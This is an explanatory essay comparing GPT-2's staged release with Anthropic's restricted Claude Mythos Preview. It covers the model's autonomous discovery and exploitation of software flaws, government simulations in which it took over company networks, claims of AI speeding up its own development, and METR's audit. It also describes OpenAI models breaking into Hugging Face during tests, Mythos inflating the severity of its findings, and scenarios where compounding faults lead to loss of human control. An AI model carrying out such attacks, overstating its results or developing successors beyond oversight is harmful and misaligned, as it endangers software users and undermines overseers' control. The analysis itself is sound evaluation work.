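From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with researchers. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, four institutions were studying how extremists might use GPT-2, what biases it had, how convincing its text was and how easily software could detect that text.

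Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) addressed this charge, though its author, a former OpenAI intern, had been "pretty shocked" by how good the model's writing was. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to how it had done so and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model.

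OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media was easier to make than ever, at a time when people relied more heavily on social media for the truth than they ever had. Clark's defence, also in MIT Technology Review, hardly depended on GPT-2 being dangerous. He said the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them.

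### What "no strong evidence of misuse" could prove

When OpenAI released the full model, it described the evidence of danger in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, giving the full model 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen some online discussion of spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone outside a research project attempt misuse.

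This evidence is about the smaller versions, because OpenAI had not released the full one. It is still relevant to the full model, because the August version was nearly as convincing and anyone eager to automate propaganda could have started with it. But they would have had less than three months to do so before OpenAI's report.

Misuse would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful. A large, clumsy disinformation campaign would probably have been noticed, but a few hundred fake product reviews might not have been. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

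The finding also doesn't show that withholding the model prevented anything. More than five groups had built their own GPT-2, so any protection depended on their restraint as well as OpenAI's, and larger models from other developers had been public since August. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to provide what it called a test case of a full staged release. By November the staged release was mostly a rehearsal, much as Clark had described it.

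Futurism concluded that OpenAI "may have overstated the threat" from GPT-2. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was harmless, but that the concern was reasonable because nobody knew in early 2019 what generating text on demand would do. These judgements are compatible, because OpenAI's concern could be reasonable given what it could have known at the time, even if it overstated the danger.

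### What Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview

Seven years later, the same phrase reappeared in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, which reported that Anthropic had created a model it considered "too dangerous to release to the general public". The article's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, that a large increase in capabilities had "led us to decide not to make it generally available". The main reason was the model's skill at cybersecurity. In tests, it had found zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and had written exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic thought the same skill would help defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

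The press phrase is a fair summary of why the public could not have the model, but it is misleading in other ways. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour check that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic also concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low, and explained in a footnote that its scaling policy had not required it to limit the release. The dangers it assessed under that policy were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, not cyberattacks.

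The phrase also makes the danger sound like a permanent property of the model. But in May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor anyone else had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models, and that it looked forward to a general release once it had them.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Five million automated tests had missed another in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find such flaws, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If that is right, other companies could expect their own models to develop the same skills.

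### Project Glasswing

The organisations with access made up Project Glasswing, which aimed to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Its members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By late May, about 50 organisations were using the model. Anthropic limited them to cybersecurity work. It monitored their use but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders testing a system often have to behave like attackers.

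Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the credits covered members' use at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text about a word long) and $125 per million output tokens. The article also compared the launch with GPT-2's and said that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt".

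Selective access also created a political problem. Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Anthropic had briefed senior American officials before the launch, but no law required it to share its findings or dictated how it chose its partners.

### Tests by the British government

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

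The harder kind was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment.

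The institute was cautious in interpreting this result because its simulated networks had no defenders watching them, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the institute gave it access to the network at the start. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once inside their systems, but that nobody could yet tell how it would do against a well-defended company.

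A later version of Mythos Preview did better, finishing the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. In the same round of tests, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead was brief.

### What the owners of the software found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the best results. It fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos Preview found in a single version of the browser, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 found in an earlier version. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs in all, up from an average of 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

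Part of the increase came from a much better harness that Mozilla's engineers had built, the software that directs a model where to look, lets it test suspected bugs and filters out its mistakes. Perhaps 35 or 40 of April's other bugs were found by running different models in the same system. Mozilla did not report how much it had used each model, so the totals don't give a fair comparison between them.

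A high-severity flaw also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because Firefox has several layers of defence and an attacker usually has to get through more than one. Mozilla saw Mythos Preview repeatedly try a route that earlier repairs had closed, and fail. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the company as saying it had found no bug "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". That limits the claim that the model's skill was superhuman, but no human team could find 271 of them in a few weeks.

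The results were very different for curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed up for access to Mythos Preview and waited weeks without getting it. He eventually received a report on curl's code that listed five supposed vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that he and his colleagues confirmed one of them, of low severity. In a passage reproduced on bubbles.town, he concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing" and that it was no better than earlier tools at finding problems.

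Curl was an unusually hard test, because experts had audited its code for years and had already run several AI tools over it. But SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that after Mythos Preview found its single bug, a community effort found 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. The scan had therefore missed much of what was left to find, which makes Stenberg's doubts look stronger.

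Anthropic's later work on curl produced at least one more impressive result. In September one of its researchers used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg rated it high severity, the first such flaw in curl since 2023. In November the scanner reported 45 more vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, confirmed five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were high quality but that they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Anthropic does not appear to disclose which model the scanner uses, so these results are only indirect evidence about Mythos.

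### Attempts with smaller models

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public would achieve little if cheap models could find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, tested this within days of the announcement. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the code containing one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found it. Fort concluded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model was more valuable than the model itself.

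The test was much easier than the one Mythos Preview had passed, because Fort had selected the flawed code in advance. Anyone searching a whole operating system has to go through a vast amount of sound code first. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of his eight models identified the whole problem, and another classified the code as secure.

A reader then suggested showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tried this with six models, three times each, and only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone. Most of the others kept reporting it.

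A model that searches code for flaws is far more useful if it raises few false alarms, even if it finds no more flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious flaw. A model that spots all 10 but also wrongly flags a fifth of the sound functions will produce about 2,000 false alarms, or 200 for every real flaw, and someone has to check them all.

Fort was open about these limits and published the failures. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that public discussion had gone well beyond what he had shown. AISLE then ran a more demanding test. Its *System Over Model* reported that a simple harness with equally small models had detected the FreeBSD flaw while scanning a whole codebase, without being told where to look. In August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) described how a researcher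 had replicated some of Anthropic's showcase findings with models that anyone could buy. People who already know that a flaw exists have an advantage even when they don't tell the model, since they know which codebase to scan and when the search has succeeded. But these later tests make it hard to argue that finding the flaws required Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

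Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations had also begun spending far more on looking for them. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same bugs. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

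This partly reconciles Stenberg's and Fort's views with Anthropic's. Mythos Preview may have been only modestly better at finding flaws, which is mainly what a maintainer wants, but it was much better at turning them into working exploits, which an attacker also needs to do. Anthropic's reason for limiting access depended mostly on the model's skill at writing exploits.

### Experts on both sides

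Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo who now works at the security firm Corridor, told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected that within about six months freely downloadable models would catch up at finding bugs, and every ransomware gang could then use them. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, was just as alarmed, although Cisco had helped to launch Glasswing as a member.

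The security writer Bruce Schneier became more sceptical over time. In April, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) called that total "an extraordinary number". In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence three days later and considered this an open question, so Schneier's flat denial went further than the public data supported.

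His other complaint, which was harder to answer, was that Anthropic had published large totals, withheld the details behind most of them and asked people to trust it. The company had a good reason for some of this secrecy. Describing a flaw before anyone has repaired it helps attackers, and the software industry normally waits 90 days before publishing details. But the secrecy also meant outsiders could check only the small fraction of findings that had reached the end of the process.

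### Repairs, and the release that followed

That fraction stayed small. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. People checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws of all kinds and knew of repairs to 97, according to figures quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026).

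Anthropic said the pace was slow because it was still early in the 90-day period and people had to confirm each bug, report it and write the fix. Some maintainers had asked it to send fewer reports. Stenberg's experience supports this. Reports of flaws, all now written with AI, overwhelmed curl's developers so badly that they accepted none in July.

Almost five months into the project, few of the findings were recorded as fixed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger at that point. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, a discrepancy Garrity could not explain. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of the findings. Among the flaws that both Claude and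 the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 92% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51%.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten of its findings were genuine, because the ledger contained more withdrawn reports than fixed ones. This objection is weaker, because withdrawing a mistaken report is faster than repairing software, so the comparison mostly reflects the repair backlog. The 245 withdrawn reports were about 9% of the ledger.

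Companies that could repair their own code did far better than volunteers. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its bugs, with more than 100 people contributing code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Glasswing, put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. Glasswing's members had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May, but Anthropic did not report how many they had repaired, so outsiders cannot calculate an overall repair rate.

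Access widened quickly. Glasswing added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a more capable successor in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes both as the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, has safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing's members, has some of them lifted. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company later changed the safeguards and agreed to closer testing with the American government before releases.

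The feared wave of attacks had not arrived by June. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which gave the general fear of AI cyberattacks some basis. But those models were being run in OpenAI's own tests, so restricting customer access would not have stopped them.

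### The two cases side by side

| Question | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company say? | People might use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text; withholding it was an experiment | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in major software; adequate safeguards do not exist yet |
| What could outsiders check? | The smaller versions directly; the full model only as chosen partners or by building their own | Government tests and published repairs; most findings remained secret |
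| What did it cost the company? | Little revenue, some goodwill among researchers | Nine weeks of general sales, up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations |
| What happened afterwards? | Full release after nine months, with no strong evidence of misuse | A successor with safeguards went on sale after nine weeks; companies repaired many flaws, volunteers few |

The biggest difference is in the second row. OpenAI was worried about how millions of people would behave once convincing text became cheap to produce, which no laboratory test could settle. Anthropic claimed there were specific flaws in software such as Firefox and curl, and outsiders could check whether those flaws existed. Stenberg refuted four of the five reports he received. If a company only wanted attention, a vaguer warning would have been safer because it would have been harder to refute.

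Anthropic also gave up more than OpenAI, though less than one would think from the figures. It valued the credits at its own prices, which are presumably well above the cost of running the model, and it was introducing some of the world's largest companies to its best product. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* argued that a company whose model is ahead of its competitors' has little to lose by delaying a sale and something to gain from the excitement. That is plausible for a delay of nine weeks, but would be much less so for a year. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for longer, but had no comparable sales to lose.

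### Why a false alarm can look like a successful precaution

People often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and may one day cite Mythos Preview as either a false alarm or a success. The outcome alone cannot show which label is right, because nothing bad happens either when withholding a dangerous model works or when the model was never dangerous.

If a company withholds a model, the absence of harm afterward is only weak evidence that the model was safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If the company withholds it, the chance of seeing no harm over the next year is 90% for a dangerous model, because the precaution usually works, and 99% for a safe one. After a year without harm, the observer should still put the chance that the model was dangerous at about 48%. If the company had instead released the model to everyone, and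 a dangerous one then had only a 30% chance of causing no visible harm while a safe one still had a 99% chance, the same year without harm would lower the figure to about 23%.

The most useful evidence therefore comes from similar models that other companies released. Models larger than GPT-2 were publicly available from August 2019, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse by November. This suggests a false alarm, but only weakly, because few months had passed and misuse was hard to detect. The nearest comparison for Mythos Preview is GPT-5.5. The uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 is some reason to think a general release of Mythos Preview in April would not have been a disaster, but Epoch AI's results suggest GPT-5.5 was substantially less capable of carrying out attacks.

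Counting repaired flaws does not settle the matter either, because a repair prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have found the flaw and used it. The OpenBSD flaw lasted 27 years without causing any known disaster, so criminals might never have noticed it, though a model that could find it for them would have made that much more likely. Most of the Firefox repairs are probably worth having either way, since Mozilla would want to fix the bugs whoever found them.

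It is fairer to judge a precaution by what the company knew when it acted, and by whether it said in advance what would change its mind. OpenAI did the second moderately well. In May 2019 it listed the factors it was weighing, including how soon others could replicate the model and whether anyone was misusing the smaller versions, and it reported on both before the final release. Anthropic named one condition, much stronger safeguards, but did not publish a measure of how strong they had to be. On 22 May it wrote that no company had safeguards good enough for models like Mythos Preview, and 18 days later it put Fable 5 on sale.

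## Statements that AI is speeding up its own development, and the measurements

Outsiders could test Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview by checking the flaws it reported. A claim that AI is speeding up a company's own research is harder to test, because nearly all the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such claims in June 2026. By November the evaluator METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data.

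### Two essays and two share filings

Anthropic confidentially submitted draft paperwork for an initial public offering on 1 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. OpenAI filed on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. The same day, OpenAI published an essay by Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

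Favaro and Clark defined recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached this point and might never do so, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. They described three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they thought unlikely. AI might do most of the work of developing AI while people still chose the research directions and judged the results, and they thought Anthropic was heading there. Or AI might take over its development completely, with the pace limited only by computing power and the search for efficiencies. They were least certain how alignment would turn out in that last case. Models might solve alignment themselves, or rare faults in today's models might compound with each generation until people lost control.

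Anthropic wrote that the world would be better off with the option of slowing or temporarily pausing work on frontier models. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But nobody had yet built the systems needed to verify this, so the statement did not restrict Anthropic in June. Anthropic made firmer but modest commitments to do research on verification, hold discussions with policymakers and other companies in the coming months, and publish what came out of them.

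*OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP article in The Star, reported that OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028 and treated it as a goal. OpenAI also proposed an international body that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Outsiders can hold OpenAI to the date, though it would be more useful if OpenAI's wording were stricter. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, DeepLearning.AI quotes the company as already seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the March 2028 target as an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. Such an AI could still need people to build its successor.

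Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, argued that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures were no longer enough. It called for legislation requiring outside testing of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers arrive sooner. The government would be able to block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal and a framework on job losses alongside the essay, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" without naming a sum.

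The proposed power to block a model applies to deployment, but a company can use a model to speed up its research long before it sells the model. Unless the law counted internal use as deployment, the company could keep using the model this way after the government blocked its release.

### Marketing, or a call for a pause?

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* objected that neither company had called for one. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, argued that both had written vaguely on purpose so that worried readers would hear concern and investors would hear ambition. It pointed out that when CNN asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, he began, "We're going to keep building it."

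ControlAI is right about the wording, because wanting the option to pause is different from asking for a pause, and Anthropic attached a condition that it could not meet alone. The evidence that the vagueness was deliberate is weaker, since people who are unsure what to do also write vaguely. ControlAI's prediction that the companies would change little of what they did has held up less well, because both delayed large training runs later in the year.

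Gary Marcus told AFP that the talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash against AI. (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) The dates fit his reading, and a conditional promise can calm people while requiring little of the company. But the dates don't show that the filings prompted the essays. Anthropic had been collecting the data in its essay for months, and it could expect questions about self-improving AI whether or not it was selling shares.

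### What Anthropic's figures measured

The essay's most quoted figure was that a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measured lines of code, not their quality.

Coding is also only part of an engineer's job. If it used to take half the day and now takes no time, the engineer can finish only twice as many projects, because each one still needs the other half of the work. If the amount of code has risen eightfold, much of it must be longer than it used to be or belong to work that nobody would have done otherwise. In Anthropic's example of such work, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four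 years.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold increase in code implied for research as a whole. In all his economic models, a researcher's effective output more than doubled, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

Anthropic had also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that if the gain were really fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI and have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It described this as very unlikely.

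Anthropic's tests of research ability gave a more detailed picture:

- Claude had to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.
- Teams of Claude agents studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power.
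- Claude proposed the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time.

A footnote weakens the third result. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In the second test, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The tests are good evidence that Claude can pursue a goal someone else has set, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the goals.

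### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one remaining threshold for automated research, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic has defined this as making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such an acceleration.

Including expectations makes sense because a company can't be sure that it has made two years of progress in one until the year is over, and by then it may have had the dangerous models for months. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than results, and Anthropic itself judges what to expect.

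In its May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) had already concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought a survey of this kind provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

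### METR inside Anthropic

METR's next study relied much less on what staff believed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and internal documents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it thought too sensitive. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

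METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate, but the team had significant disagreements.

The main published evidence is an index of test scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes by hugobowne, explains that Anthropic's version combines results from hundreds of tests and about 300 models. A statistical method puts each test's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period, then divides the second slope by the first.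 If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

METR reported a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put it at about 1.7 in an earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5. The figure rose because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anyone outside Anthropic would have had trouble seeing the acceleration in October.

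METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and was not yet making major contributions on its own. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The gap between 12 and METR's estimate of 2 shows how misleading such self-reports can be.

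METR also said its estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic had improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. The estimate might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, or because the index had sometimes understated the effect of new models in the real world. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident.

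### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information but could not change METR's overall conclusions, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

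Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, and they always favor withholding the same details, since those most useful to a rival are also the ones Anthropic would most like to keep secret. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. That would let someone other than METR check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

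METR also compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Because of the removals, METR could not explain in detail how large the understatement was. The understatement matters because Anthropic uses its risk reports to justify going ahead. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR in, since it had no legal duty to do so and could not have removed METR's conclusion.

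### Twice as fast as what?

METR wrote that "Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as between October 2023 and October 2025 (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's threshold is also two years of progress in one, but it is based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024, while METR used a later period for comparison.

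If the average pace from 2018 to 2024 is defined as one unit a year, the threshold is two units in a year. Anthropic's pace during METR's baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, is unknown, so the table uses invented values for it.

| Pace during METR's baseline period | Twice that pace | Compared with the threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 units a year | 1.4 | Well short |
| 1 unit a year | 2 | Just reached |
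| 1.3 units a year | 2.6 | Well past |

The evidence about the baseline is mixed. METR suspects that Anthropic improved unusually slowly at first, which would favour the top row. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these models appeared in late 2024. If they had already raised Anthropic's pace during the baseline period, the bottom row is more likely. METR's own uncertainty is just as large, since even if the middle row is right, a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 could be above or below the threshold.

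The cause of the acceleration may matter as well. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. If only that part counts, Anthropic would still be slightly short of the threshold in the middle row. Finally, the threshold concerns AI progress, while the index measures scores on a particular set of tests. Language models from 2018 could do so few of today's tests that it would be hard to extend the index back that far.

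Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of her colleagues' report and the policy, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. That interpretation is reasonable, but METR's figure alone doesn't establish it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said its judgement was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not concede that its existing models had doubled the pace of research. The decision matters because the policy's two remaining promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors, concern models of about this ability.

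The announcement carries more weight in an S-1 than it would in an essay. People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company under the Securities Act of 1933 if the document contained an important false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The regulator also reviews the document first, and its staff may ask the company to substantiate its claims, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains.

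The law gives investors less protection when a company states an expectation. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if it omits facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading. Investors who read Anthropic's statement can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic expects this acceleration and has some basis for the belief, but they can't conclude that it will happen.

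A duty of accuracy is especially useful here because Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how much AI is speeding up its work. Mowshowitz read the original S-1 closely and concluded that "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for AI that builds its own successor, was the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. An investor might see rapid acceleration as the best reason to buy the shares. But Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reported that Anthropic also warned in the filing that AI-assisted research could improve its models faster than it could develop safety measures for them. The law penalizes both exaggerating good news and hiding bad news. However, it protects people who lose money on the shares and does nothing to make Anthropic follow its safety policy.

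### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its research had not accelerated significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

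Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

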